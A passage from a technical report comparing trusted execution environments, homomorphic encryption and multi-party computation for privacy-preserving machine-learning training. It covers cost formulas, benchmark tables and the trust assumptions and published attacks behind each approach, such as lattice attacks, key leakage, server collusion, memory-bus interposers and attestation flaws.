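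Newer hardware may shorten or avoid the detour. The TDISP standard lets a confidential VM accept a device into its protected area, so the device can read the VM's memory directly over an encrypted link. If the GPU and the network card both support TDISP, they can again transfer data directly to each other. Blackwell GPUs can use TDISP with a compatible processor, but the server that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. The other way is to connect more GPUs through one encrypted NVLink network. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts all the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a single rack.

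## How do the costs compare?

Training on several protected GPUs took 11% to 48% longer than on unprotected ones. HE and MPC can slow training by a factor of hundreds or more, depending on the model, batch size and network. A simple formula for each mechanism helps predict which of these three will matter most.

### A formula for each mechanism

The time for one MPC training step is roughly

time ≈ rounds × network delay + bytes ÷ bandwidth + local computation

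Xie and colleagues give enough detail about VeilTune, their system for fine-tuning a language model between two parties, to test this. On their emulated WAN, one step on a batch of short film reviews took 664 seconds. Excluding the optimiser, the step has 1,208 rounds, which take 48 seconds at 40 milliseconds each. The true figure may be closer to 24 seconds, because 40 milliseconds is the round-trip time and the two parties can send at the same time.

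Transferring the data takes far longer. Xie and colleagues list 25.9 GB per party for this step. This must include both sent and received data, because sending that much in one direction over the 200-megabit (25 MB) per second link would take 1,036 seconds, longer than the whole step. The same is true on the LAN, where it would take 69 seconds and the step took 60. Each direction therefore carries about 13 GB, and both can run at once, so the transfer takes 518 seconds, or 78% of the step. Local computation takes about 24 seconds, judging by the LAN run. The optimiser's rounds and imperfect use of the link probably account for the rest.

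Data volume therefore matters much more than delay here. With the same 40-millisecond delay but the LAN's bandwidth of 3 gigabits per second, the step would take roughly 110 seconds. Removing the delay but keeping the slow link would save less than 50 seconds. VeilTune's versions of softmax, GELU and other non-linear functions save 457 rounds and 6.0 GB per step compared with CrypTen's standard ones. On this WAN, the reduction in rounds saves about 18 seconds and the reduction in traffic saves about 120.

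The hospitals' logistic regression is the opposite case. Each training step has 5 rounds, and each server sends 352.5 KB. On the same WAN, the rounds take up to 0.2 seconds and sending the data takes 0.014 seconds. One pass over the 45,000 loan records from the HE example (44 batches) would take 5 to 10 seconds under MPC, compared with a little over 4 seconds under HE on one GPU. On the LAN, the same pass needs about 0.2 seconds of communication. HE can therefore be faster than MPC for a very small model on a slow network.

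For HE, the formula is

time ≈ bootstraps × time per bootstrap + key switches × time per key switch + everything else

Key switches include rotations and the clean-up after multiplying two ciphertexts. In FELID, the encrypted fine-tuning system of Zhang and colleagues, one batch takes 919 bootstraps at 0.44 seconds each. Bootstraps, including those in the optimiser, take 407 of the 651 seconds, and the matrix products, which consist largely of key switches, take another 232. The older method that they re-ran took 0.48 seconds per bootstrap, so nearly all the saving in bootstrapping came from doing fewer of them. The formula omits network delay because a single data owner sends the encrypted records once and then waits.

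For a TEE, the formula is

time ≈ cleartext time + encrypted exchanges × fixed delay + encrypted bytes ÷ bandwidth

The last two terms resemble those for MPC, but the delays are around ten microseconds instead of tens of milliseconds, and the path to a protected GPU carries about 10 GB per second. At that rate, the 45,000 loan records, about 4.5 MB, transfer in half a millisecond. A terabyte of hospital scans would take 100 seconds on every pass over the data, which could be noticeable if the model is small. The formula leaves out the time to start and attest a confidential VM, which Asad and Grunseid also did not measure. That time should matter only for very short runs.

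Overheads are similar for inference. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), two language models lost 17.7% and 21.1% of their throughput on one protected GPU.

### MPC and HE on the same hardware

Most published timings come from different machines, models and networks. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) removed much of this variation in *Beyond Latency* by running two kinds of MPC and CKKS-based HE on the same type of server, with an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. One kind of MPC converts shares into bits for each comparison, as CrypTen does, and the other uses function secret sharing. They measured only inference, and the HE server held the model's weights in cleartext.

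The table shows seconds per prediction, including the offline phase. ResNet-20 is an image classifier with 270,000 parameters, and BERT-Base is a language model with 110 million parameters, run on an input of 128 tokens. The fast network is a LAN with a bandwidth of 1 GB per second and a delay of 0.02 milliseconds. The slow network is a WAN with a bandwidth of 70 MB per second and a delay of 70 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues calculated the network times from the number of rounds and the size of the messages.

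| Model and network | Inputs per batch (MPC) | MPC, bit conversion | MPC, function secret sharing | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, fast | 1 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-20, fast | 128 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-20, slow | 1 | 14 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-20, slow | 128 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| BERT-Base, fast | 1 | 9.1 | 24 | 149 |
| BERT-Base, fast | 128 | 5.9 | 25 | 149 |
| BERT-Base, slow | 1 | 243 | 301 | 149 |
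| BERT-Base, slow | 128 | 59 | about 330 | 149 |

The HE figures for BERT-Base are estimates. Its largest layer did not fit in the GPU's memory, so Huang and colleagues timed a smaller layer and scaled up the result.

MPC is faster than HE in every comparison on the fast network, but HE is faster for a single input on the slow one. For ResNet-20, more bandwidth doesn't remove HE's advantage. With the same 70-millisecond delay and a link of 50 GB per second, MPC still took 7 and 14 seconds, because nearly all of that time is spent on communication rounds. More bandwidth does change the result for BERT-Base, where function secret sharing took 55 seconds at 1 GB per second, about a third of HE's time.

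Batching helps MPC because the inputs in a batch share rounds. With 128 images at once on the slow network, the time per image under bit conversion fell from 14 seconds to 0.7, which is faster than HE. Function secret sharing gains less because it has fewer rounds and its keys grow with the batch. Since training normally works in batches, it resembles the 128-input rows more than the single-input ones. However, the table does not capture any gain from batching in HE, because Huang and colleagues ran HE on one input at a time to save memory. HE training systems do share some work between inputs. Mihara packs 48 images into a batch, and Zhang and colleagues pack 16 texts.

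Function secret sharing looks much better if the servers already have their keys. A single BERT-Base prediction on the slow network then takes 47 seconds instead of 301. But if the servers run out of keys and have to wait for the dealer, the rate for ResNet-20 in batches of 128 on this network falls from about 6 images per second to 0.4. In one simulation, 200 such batches needed 3.8 TB of keys. Running out would be a serious problem in a long training run, which uses up keys at every step without a break. However, the hospitals know the number of steps beforehand, so the dealer can prepare all the keys before training starts if the servers have enough storage.

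### Memory, money and energy

HE needs the most GPU memory. In tests by Huang and colleagues, ResNet-20 took 28 GB with all its keys loaded, and they estimate 112 GB for the largest layer of BERT-Base. MPC with bit conversion needed 4 GB for all of BERT-Base. Function secret sharing needed 1.8 GB of GPU memory, but the keys for a single prediction filled about 19 GB of main memory. If HE ciphertexts don't fit on the GPU and have to move to and from main memory, the largest matrix product in BERT-Base could become 30 times slower. Training needs more memory than inference because the server has to keep encrypted results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

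A method's price and its running time depend on different things. Huang and colleagues assumed a price of about $0.001 per second for a server with one GPU, and $0.02 per GB for data sent over a fast private link. Renting the port for that link cost another $0.0236 per second, more than twenty times the price of the server, so a faster network can shorten a run but make it more expensive. Data charges made up most of the cost of both kinds of MPC, bit conversion and function secret sharing. Bit conversion was often cheaper than function secret sharing and sometimes cheaper than HE, whose cost is almost entirely GPU time.

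As a rough comparison for training, one FELID batch would cost about $0.65 in GPU time at these prices. One VeilTune step on the LAN would cost about $0.64, with $0.52 for traffic and $0.12 for the two servers, but would take less than a tenth of the time. Both systems ran on newer GPUs that are more expensive to rent, which would raise FELID's cost more because all of it is GPU time. VeilTune's dealer would add about $0.14 for its material.

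HE also used the most energy in most settings, but on the slow WAN, sending the keys for function secret sharing used more. Bit conversion used the least, even though for small models up to nearly half of its energy went to processors waiting for messages. Huang and colleagues calculated these figures by multiplying typical power draws by running times, and left out the network's own energy use. They cite estimates of about 850 joules per GB for a WAN. At that rate, the traffic of one VeilTune step uses 22 kilojoules, as much as a busy GPU uses in a minute and a half.

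### What encrypted weights and backward passes add

The HE figures in the table above would be worse for training, because the server would have to multiply by encrypted weights and regularly bootstrap them. Multiplying by encrypted weights took Kanpak and colleagues seven times as long as multiplying by unencrypted ones.

In FELID, a full training step takes 1.75 times as long as the forward pass alone. In VeilTune on the LAN, it takes only 1.36 times as long, because the backward pass needs hardly any comparisons, which are MPC's most expensive operation.

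Both systems keep most of the model's weights public, so their results understate the time and communication that full training needs. Xie and colleagues quote results from SecP-Tuning, measured on that team's hardware, for fine-tuning all the weights of RoBERTa-large under MPC. On the film reviews, this took 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB of communication per party on a LAN, compared with 2.5 hours and 3.9 TB for VeilTune. Full training was also slightly less accurate (85.4% against 86.4%), though each task had only 16 training examples per class. An organisation with little data may therefore lose no accuracy by using VeilTune, as long as the original model can be public.

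### Two smaller comparisons

*A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (Taubert, Skuta and Lorünser, 2026) also covers only inference. It compares SPU for MPC with Concrete-ML, which uses the TFHE scheme, for HE, both without GPUs. The MPC parties seem to have run on one machine, so the reported times would include little or no network delay.

| Task | MPC (SPU), seconds | HE (Concrete-ML), seconds |
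|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 10 features | 0.079 | 0.005 |
| Linear regression, 500 features | 0.079 | 0.078 |
| Product of two 100 × 100 matrices | 0.078 | 2.8 |
| ReLU on 32 numbers | 0.048 | 8.1 |
| Sigmoid on 32 numbers | 0.078 | 8.1 |

MPC takes nearly the same time whatever the size of the task, which suggests that most of that time is fixed overhead. HE takes less time on small tasks, but its running time grows with the amount of arithmetic. HE was 17 times faster than MPC for the smallest regression but only matched it for the largest. With small convolutional networks, some HE predictions took more than three hours on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

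Taubert and colleagues recommend HE for regressions and other simple models. This advice does not apply directly to training, because a linear regression needs no activation function to make predictions, while the hospitals need 1,024 sigmoids per training step. Those sigmoids would take over four minutes at Concrete-ML's speed. A complete CKKS training iteration, including a bootstrap, took 16 seconds on a CPU, because CKKS evaluates the sigmoid for all patients at once. The choice of HE scheme can therefore matter as much as the choice between HE and MPC.

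Only one of these studies ran all three mechanisms on the same machine. *The High-Level Practical Overview of Open-Source Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Solutions* (Kuźniewski, Matusiewicz and Sapiecha, 2022) measured the time to classify one handwritten digit with a network of two 128-neuron layers. This took 1.2 milliseconds in an SGX enclave, 136 and 1,325 milliseconds with two MPC libraries, and 1,519 milliseconds with HE. The enclave was about six times slower than cleartext, and HE about 800 times slower. On a small convolutional network, the enclave was nearly 40 times slower than cleartext, a far larger slowdown than on today's protected GPUs. The ranking fits the other evidence, but the measurements are old, and all three researchers worked for Intel, which makes SGX.

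### Which published training results could others reproduce?

For their 2024 survey, Khan and colleagues set out to benchmark 23 protected training techniques to check published results, but they reproduced results for only four, all of them MPC systems. None of the HE papers they surveyed came with public code. They found public code for 8 of 15 MPC systems, but some of it lacked usable documentation and some needed GPUs they didn't have.

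Even the four successes were partial. Khan and colleagues ran every party on virtual machines in a local cloud and did no LAN or WAN experiments.

- For SecureML, they used an outsider's code, which covers only linear regression. It reached 92.98% accuracy, but they had no timing or traffic figures to compare with the paper's.
- SecureNN trained LeNet, a small image network, for one pass over the data in 137 seconds, with 21 GB of communication.
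- Falcon's code reported no accuracy. One party's traffic on LeNet was 3.3 GB, although the published total for all three parties was only 1.8 GB. Khan and colleagues estimate that the true total is about 10 GB.
- AriaNN, which uses function secret sharing, reached 97.96% and 97.92% on two simple networks, close to the published 98.0% and 98.3%. On LeNet it reached 89.36%, far below the published 99.2%.

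Accuracy claims for simple networks therefore seem fairly reliable, but the traffic figures need more caution. The Falcon discrepancy is more than fivefold, which is large enough to change which system looks best.

Many older HE training times are also extrapolated from partial runs. Khan and colleagues list between 60,000 and 846,000 hours for one early system, which they calculated by multiplying the time for a single batch by the number of batches and passes through the data. Some timings also cover only part of the work. *Neural Network Training With Homomorphic Encryption* (2020) used diagonal packing to cut an iteration from 28.5 to 9.25 seconds, but Mihara notes that the client restored the exhausted ciphertexts between updates, so the server did no bootstrapping.

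Reporting has improved since the survey. Mihara's time comes from a complete run of 1,000 updates, including every bootstrap, and the code is public. Zhang and colleagues have also released their code, but their nine-day figure for the paraphrase task is still an estimate from the time per batch.

### How costs grow with the model and the number of parties

The resources needed to train a model in a TEE grow in proportion to those needed to train it on cleartext. Once the model needs several GPUs or machines, encrypted traffic between them adds overhead.

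HE's running time depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic. ResNet-50 takes larger images than ResNet-20 and needs about 100 times as much arithmetic per image, and Huang and colleagues found that its HE prediction took 96 times as long. MPC with bit conversion took 34 times as long on the fast network but only 4 times as long on the slow one, where the number of rounds matters more than the amount of arithmetic. HE also slows down the most as texts get longer.

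In MPC, traffic depends more on the number of comparisons and other non-linear functions than on the number of weights. VeilTune's Yelp texts are about six times as long as its film reviews (an average of 100 tokens against 17), and a training step on them sends about five times as much data. Softmax traffic grows faster, from 3.1 to 30.4 GB, because attention compares every token in a text with every other. The optimiser's traffic stays at 3.3 GB because it depends only on the number of trainable weights.

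Adding data owners raises costs little if they outsource the work, but adding computing parties raises them more. Each computing party needs its own hardware, and MPC traffic can grow quickly. When n parties open a masked value, each sends its share to all the others, which takes n(n − 1) messages, or 2 for two parties, 12 for four and 90 for ten. If the parties instead send their shares to one of them, which adds them up and returns the result, ten parties need only 18 messages, but each opening takes two rounds instead of one. According to Liu and colleagues, moving from a WAN to a LAN also brings larger speedups with more than two parties, so a slow network slows larger groups more.

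Under HE with a joint key, extra owners add messages rather than arithmetic for the server.

### Accelerator chips and faster networks

HE could gain more than MPC from faster processors because almost all its time goes into arithmetic. Researchers have published designs for dedicated HE chips, including F1, CraterLake and BTS, but in April 2026 Huang and colleagues knew of none for sale. The HE training systems published in November 2026 by Mihara and by Zhang and colleagues both ran on ordinary GPUs.

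A chip that did every HE operation 100 times faster would cut a FELID batch from 651 seconds to about 6.5, well under VeilTune's 60 seconds on a LAN. It is unknown whether such a chip would achieve this in training, since it would also need enough memory for the ciphertexts and keys. Huang and colleagues modelled a similar change for inference by letting computation improve up to 100 times more than the network. HE still struggled to match function secret sharing when the servers already had their keys, but overtook it when the comparison included the time to make and send them.

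A faster network could also speed up MPC, if the parties agree to put their machines near each other. Liu and colleagues optimistically estimate that MPC could become up to a thousand times faster by moving from a WAN to a fast LAN, rewriting the software for it and using more processor cores. So far they have measured a speedup of about ten times from the software changes.

### Training costs side by side

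The rows below use different models, data, batch sizes and hardware, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Mechanism and source | What the system trained | Machines | One step | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HE, *FIDESlib* | Logistic regression, 1,024 records per batch | 1 × RTX 4090 | 0.02 s, or 0.17 s with a bootstrap | About 4 s for one pass over 45,000 records (estimate) |
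| HE, Mihara | Digit network with 6,832 weights | 1 × RTX 4090 | 2.7 s | 49 minutes |
| HE, Zhang and colleagues | LoRA on a 2-layer BERT | 1 × H200 | 651 s | Nearly 9 days (estimate) |
| MPC on a LAN, Xie and colleagues | LoRA on 8 of RoBERTa-large's 24 blocks | 2 × A100 | 60 s | 2.5 hours |
| MPC on a WAN, Xie and colleagues | The same | 2 × A100 | 664 s | 27.7 hours |
| MPC on a LAN, *SecP-Tuning* | All the weights of RoBERTa-large | A100 GPUs | Not available | 65.9 hours |
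| TEE, Asad and Grunseid | Dense model with 41 billion weights | 8 × B200 | 15.8 s (13.95 s unprotected) | Not available |

The TEE is by far the fastest of the three. Its step took about six times as long as Mihara's for a model with six million times as many weights, though it ran on far more powerful hardware. In cleartext, the VeilTune step takes roughly half a trillion arithmetic operations, which a data-centre GPU can finish in about a tenth of a second. Even if a TEE made that 50% slower, the step would run hundreds of times faster than it does under MPC on a LAN.

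The FELID and VeilTune steps are about the same size. FELID passes 16 texts of 128 tokens through two protected layers, so those layers process about 4,100 tokens. VeilTune passes 32 texts averaging 17 tokens through eight layers, which process about 4,350 tokens and are a third wider. HE on one H200 took 651 seconds for a step of this size. MPC took about a tenth of that on the LAN and almost exactly as long as HE on the WAN.

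## Whom must the data owners trust?

If only speed mattered, the hospitals would choose a TEE. HE and MPC make sense only if the hospitals have reason to distrust the chip, its maker or the people who can open the server. But HE and MPC depend on assumptions of their own, and some of those look less safe than they did a few years ago.

### The hard problem behind homomorphic encryption

An HE server holds a ciphertext of every record and can keep copies indefinitely. The records stay hidden only while nobody can solve the ring learning with errors problem fast enough to find the key s. This is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions. According to a project report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, every proposal for standardising fully homomorphic encryption relies on lattice problems. The hospitals therefore can't reduce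 this risk by choosing an HE scheme based on different mathematics.

Attacks on sparse keys improved in 2026. Many designers use these keys, in which nearly all the coefficients of s are zero, because they leave bootstrapping a smaller multiple of q to remove, so the server can remove it with a shorter polynomial. But there are far fewer sparse keys than dense ones, which makes it easier to guess part of the key. In *Careful with the Ring*, Hou and Jiang (2026) used the algebraic structure of the polynomials to speed up the guessing. They re-estimated the security of 16 sparse-key parameter sets from recent papers, and 12 fell below the usual target of 128 bits. Their attack reduced the work by up to 13 bits, a factor of about 8,000. In *An Improved Hybrid Dual Attack on LWE with Sparse Secrets*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a fast version of BGV, an HE scheme for whole numbers,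 was up to 18 bits weaker than its designers had claimed.

An attack on a 115-bit scheme still takes about 4 × 10³⁴ operations, so nobody can read these ciphertexts today. But several published parameter sets no longer meet the 128-bit target, which has not changed. Hospitals that copy a sparse-key set from an older paper need to recalculate its security, and they may have to accept fewer levels or a larger N. Designers leave little margin for drops in estimated security. Mihara's parameters for training the digit network, for example, had an estimated 129 to 131 bits.

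A second result is a quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026. An internal version of its model Claude found the algorithm, which solves some versions of ring learning with errors much faster than earlier methods when the inputs are very large. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recounts how two researchers independently found a fatal mistake in an earlier claim against lattices eight days after it appeared. Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), however, reports that a computer has checked the proof of the 2026 result.

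The algorithm is far too slow to use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work before publication, estimates that attacking even the smallest standard parameters would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only when the polynomials are extremely long. The new standards for key exchange and signatures use polynomials with 256 to 1,024 coefficients, and Ryan advises organisations that use them to do nothing for now.

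HE is probably more exposed to the new attack than the key exchange standards are, because CKKS raises its security by making polynomials longer, typically 32,768 or 65,536 coefficients, whereas the standards use more polynomials of the same length. Under the best earlier attacks, doubling the polynomial length N while keeping the modulus Q the same roughly doubles the security in bits. Under the new attack, the number of bits grows only with the square of log N, which rises by 14%, from 225 to 256, when N goes from 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶. If someone made the attack practical, lengthening the polynomials would therefore be a poor defence.

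CIRG expects better attacks soon but considers it an open question whether they will threaten practical systems. It reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, but it also mentions separate work on an algorithm for structured lattices whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. None of this seems to have changed the recommended parameters for HE. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, which two parties can do when they exchange keys but the hospitals can't do with HE.

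### Keys, shared results and a dishonest server

Stealing the decryption key is much easier than solving a lattice problem to break the encryption. Anyone who has the key can use a laptop to decrypt every record without leaving a trace in the server's logs. With a threshold key that requires all three hospitals, hospital A can protect its records by refusing to take part in decryption, so it has to trust only its own staff and software.

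CKKS can also reveal the key s through correct results. Exact HE schemes round away the small error in c₀ + c₁s, but CKKS leaves it in the result. Anyone who sees both the ciphertext and the unrounded result has an equation in which s is the only unknown. Suppose the polynomials are single numbers modulo 101, with c₀ = 47, c₁ = 30 and a decrypted result of 52. Then 30s must equal 5 modulo 101, and the only solution is s = 17, because 30 × 17 = 510, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 101.

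Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that this works on real ciphertexts. They recovered complete keys from the main open-source libraries of the time after calculations common in machine learning, such as averages and the logistic function, without anyone departing from the protocol. If the hospitals train under HE and then give the finished weights to the server's operator to make predictions, the operator has both the encrypted weights and their decrypted values. It could work out s and decrypt all the records it has stored.

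The hospitals can fix this by adding random noise to a result before sharing it. If they add 3 and publish 55, the equation gives s = 7, which is wrong. In a real ciphertext, each of the thousands of coefficients gets its own noise, and the equations no longer determine the key if the noise is much larger than the error. The noise also makes the result less precise. Mihara's bootstrapping leaves about 17 accurate bits, and noise a thousand times larger than the error would remove ten of them, leaving weights accurate to about 0.008. To share weights more accurately, the hospitals need more precise arithmetic at the end of training, and probably a larger Q.

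Researchers are still studying how much noise is enough. *Security of Fully Homomorphic Encryption for privacy-preserving machine learning* (Johansson, 2026) describes a Lund University project that is testing a new attack on this kind of noise and one on keys with few non-zero coefficients.

HE also doesn't verify the server's work. Anyone with the public key can make valid ciphertexts, so the server could skip half the training steps, leave out hospital B's patients or return made-up weights. This can harm the hospitals' privacy as well as their model. Key holders can't check what a ciphertext contains before decrypting it, so the server could submit C's encrypted records as the finished weights, and A and B would see them when the three hospitals decrypted the result together.

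The hospitals could check the server's work more cheaply than with cryptographic proofs by giving the same ciphertexts and program to two competing cloud companies and comparing the encrypted results before decrypting anything. This works because the server's part of CKKS involves no random choices, which is also why Mihara's GPU and processor runs could produce identical weights. The check doubles the price and fails only if both companies cheat in the same way. Testing the finished model on patient data that the hospitals held back is cheaper still, but it would catch only a model that works badly and would miss one that the server altered subtly.

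### Who runs the computing parties

The security of secret sharing doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem. One share of a record reveals nothing, however powerful the attacker's computers are. Practical systems add some ordinary encryption, for example to compress the keys for function secret sharing, but the central assumption is that the parties holding the shares won't pool enough of them to reconstruct the records.

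The data owners must also trust the dealer, because either server can unmask the records with the dealer's help. In the two-server arrangement, any two of P, Q and the dealer can therefore read everything, as any two servers can in a three-server protocol with an honest majority. Hospital A is better off if it runs one of the two servers, as the data owner does in VeilTune. Its records are then safe unless the other server's operator colludes with the dealer.

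Two operators can collude without leaving a trace by finishing the training run correctly and then, a year later, combining the shares they kept. Authenticated shares don't detect this, because they catch a server that sends a wrong value, and here every value was correct. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that collusion doesn't happen, and the hospitals have to judge in advance how likely the operators are to collude. Defenders of MPC can point out that the hospitals choose the operators. A health regulator and a university have little reason to collude, and two rival companies that did so would each give the other a damaging secret.

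Splitting data into secret shares on two servers gives little protection if one company runs both. An administrator with access to both servers can copy both sets of shares, a thief needs only one stolen password, and a court can order the company to hand over everything. The hospitals must then trust a single organisation, which they could have done without secret sharing at a tiny fraction of the cost.

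Liu and colleagues propose putting separately owned machines in one data centre, which is a less clear case. Locked cages and separate administrators protect each owner's machines from the other owners. But the company that owns the building controls the doors and the power, and one court has authority over all the machines.

Servers in separate buildings can still share weaknesses. They usually run the same MPC software, so a malicious update could send both sets of shares to an attacker.

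The operators can at least limit how long an attacker has to collect shares by changing the shares periodically. Suppose P holds 62 and Q holds 45 as shares of 7. They agree on a random number, say 20, which P adds and Q subtracts, leaving them with 82 and 25. An attacker who copied P's old share in January and Q's new one in March gets 62 + 25 = 87, which does not reveal the 7. Both servers must delete their old shares, and changing the shares does not protect against operators who collude.

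### The chip maker and its patches

Data owners who use a TEE, such as hospitals, have to trust its manufacturer because they can't inspect the chips themselves. Intel and AMD certify the keys that sign attestations, and NVIDIA does the same for its GPUs, so training on a protected GPU usually means trusting two manufacturers. A thief or government that obtained one of these companies' certifying keys could make any computer look like a genuine TEE. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has stated that confidential computing alone does not meet the requirements for digital sovereignty.

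The manufacturers' record gives some reason for caution. *SGX.fail* lists hardware attacks on nearly every kind of TEE in use, including Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV and Arm's TrustZone. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk adds several from 2023 to 2025, including HyperTheft, which extracted a model's weights. In February 2025, Google found a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, the processor's internal instructions, on machines protected by SEV-SNP.

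Two more attacks on SEV-SNP became public in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich used Mior to read and change the memory of a confidential VM, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. Mior also let a malicious VM present the measurements of a harmless one, which would defeat the hospitals' main safeguard of checking those measurements before sending their keys. Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM, though the researchers had modified the VM to pause at the right moment.

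Both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the firmware that starts the server. A cloud company controls both. AMD accepts that its protection should hold against such a company and has issued fixes. It lists firmware and microcode dated August, and it planned to send server makers complete updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. The hospitals then have to wait for the cloud company to install them. A hospital can check that it has, and refuse machines with old firmware, because AMD's chips derive the key that signs attestations partly from the firmware version.

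### Programs that hide their memory accesses

Patches don't help when the training program itself leaks information. A TEE hides the contents of memory, but the hypervisor can often observe which areas of memory a program uses and when. The hospitals' gradient step avoids this leak because it reads every entry of every record in the same order, whatever the values are.

Matching patients in a vertical split is riskier because a program that looks up each identifier in a table accesses a memory location that depends on the identifier. Language models have a similar problem because they first look up a list of numbers for each word, and the list's position in the table reveals the word.

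The defence is to make the program oblivious, which means that its memory accesses don't depend on the data. To look up a word, an oblivious program reads every row of the word table and multiplies all but the right one by zero. BERT's table has about 30,000 rows, so each lookup takes about 30,000 times as many reads, which is acceptable for short texts. To match patients, the program can sort the hospitals' lists with a fixed sequence of comparisons. A standard sequence for 65,536 entries has about 4.5 million comparisons, which a processor can do in well under a second. Many small neural networks need no change because they do the same matrix products for every input.

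However, oblivious programs don't stop an attacker who can watch the memory chips. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on an AMD processor, even though the signing program took the same steps whatever the key was.

### Attacks through the memory bus

*TEE.fail* exploits a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. Under a fixed key, identical data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. Suppose the hospitals' program loads patients' labels one after another into the same place in memory, and nothing else in that block changes. Each label is 0 or 1, so only two ciphertexts appear there, and someone who records the memory traffic can sort the patients into two groups without decrypting anything.

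Recording this traffic requires an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. Several teams have since built it for far less, including those behind the WireTap attack (SecurityWeek) and the Battering RAM attack, which KU Leuven researchers developed with the University of Birmingham (KU Leuven). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a device that makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data.

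| Attack | Published | Price of the device | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Broke the attestation of Intel's SGX on servers with older memory |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | Read and changed memory that SGX protects |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Took an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, and signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |
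| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Read the memory of a confidential VM under Intel's TDX, and gave a rogue VM the measurements of a trusted one |

A stolen attestation key does the most damage, because an attacker can use a key from one machine to sign a quote for a VM that has no protection. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer. A hospital that followed every step of the procedure would get a valid quote and send the key to its data, and the attacker would read its records. An interposer can't reach the GPU's memory, which is in a sealed package, but that doesn't help if the records are never sent to a protected GPU.

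The manufacturers say their products do not promise protection against these attacks. Intel (2025) points out that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public register of security flaws. Its later announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel recommends a stricter memory mode against attacks like Battering RAM. According to *DDRop*, that mode would stop an attacker from tampering with another customer's VM, but not from forging the measurements of the attacker's own VM.

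A complete fix requires new hardware. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the encryption. Older SGX chips for personal computers did vary the ciphertext with every write, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory, while server chips can protect up to 1 TB. Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic in *TEE Anchor*.

As the manufacturers say, a guarded data centre makes such attacks difficult. But many customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust the company that runs the data centre, and that company controls who gets to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues name dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as possible routes. Their device takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack runs in software. If hospital A hosted the server to avoid the cloud company, B and C would have to trust A's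 technicians instead.

The hospitals can check that the machine is in the data centre they chose. Otherwise an attacker could take the key from a server in a garage and pose as the cloud company. In Sakurai's system, the company signs a certificate for the unique number of each of its processors. The hospital compares that number with the one in the attestation, which adds about 5 milliseconds. AMD has a similar scheme for cloud companies and Intel has one for machine owners, but each covers only its maker's chips. Under all three schemes, the hospitals must instead trust the company's guards and hiring, and Sakurai's design explicitly leaves attackers who can reach the company's own machines out of scope.

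### A genuine quote from the wrong machine

A hospital can also send its data to the wrong machine without anyone touching the hardware. Some systems deliver the quote while the hospital and the VM are still setting up their TLS connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a technical draft based on a paper accepted at the ESORICS 2026 conference, examines seven ways to tie the quote to the connection. The researchers modelled each one in ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks. All seven allowed an attacker to pass on a quote from one machine while the client was connected to another.

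The attacker first needs the short-lived private key that the VM created for the connection. According to SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which reproduces the public record of the flaw, the quote authenticates this key but not the connection itself, so anyone who has the key can impersonate the VM. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues stress that the key can leak without physical access, for instance if the VM generates it from poor random numbers. They cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. The procedure described earlier, in which each hospital encrypts its data key with a public key named in the quote, is similarly vulnerable, because anyone who steals the VM's private key can read the data key.

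The affected products include Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both Intel and AMD hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also lists Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. According to Sardar in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, an extensive outside review of Meta's system had missed the problem.

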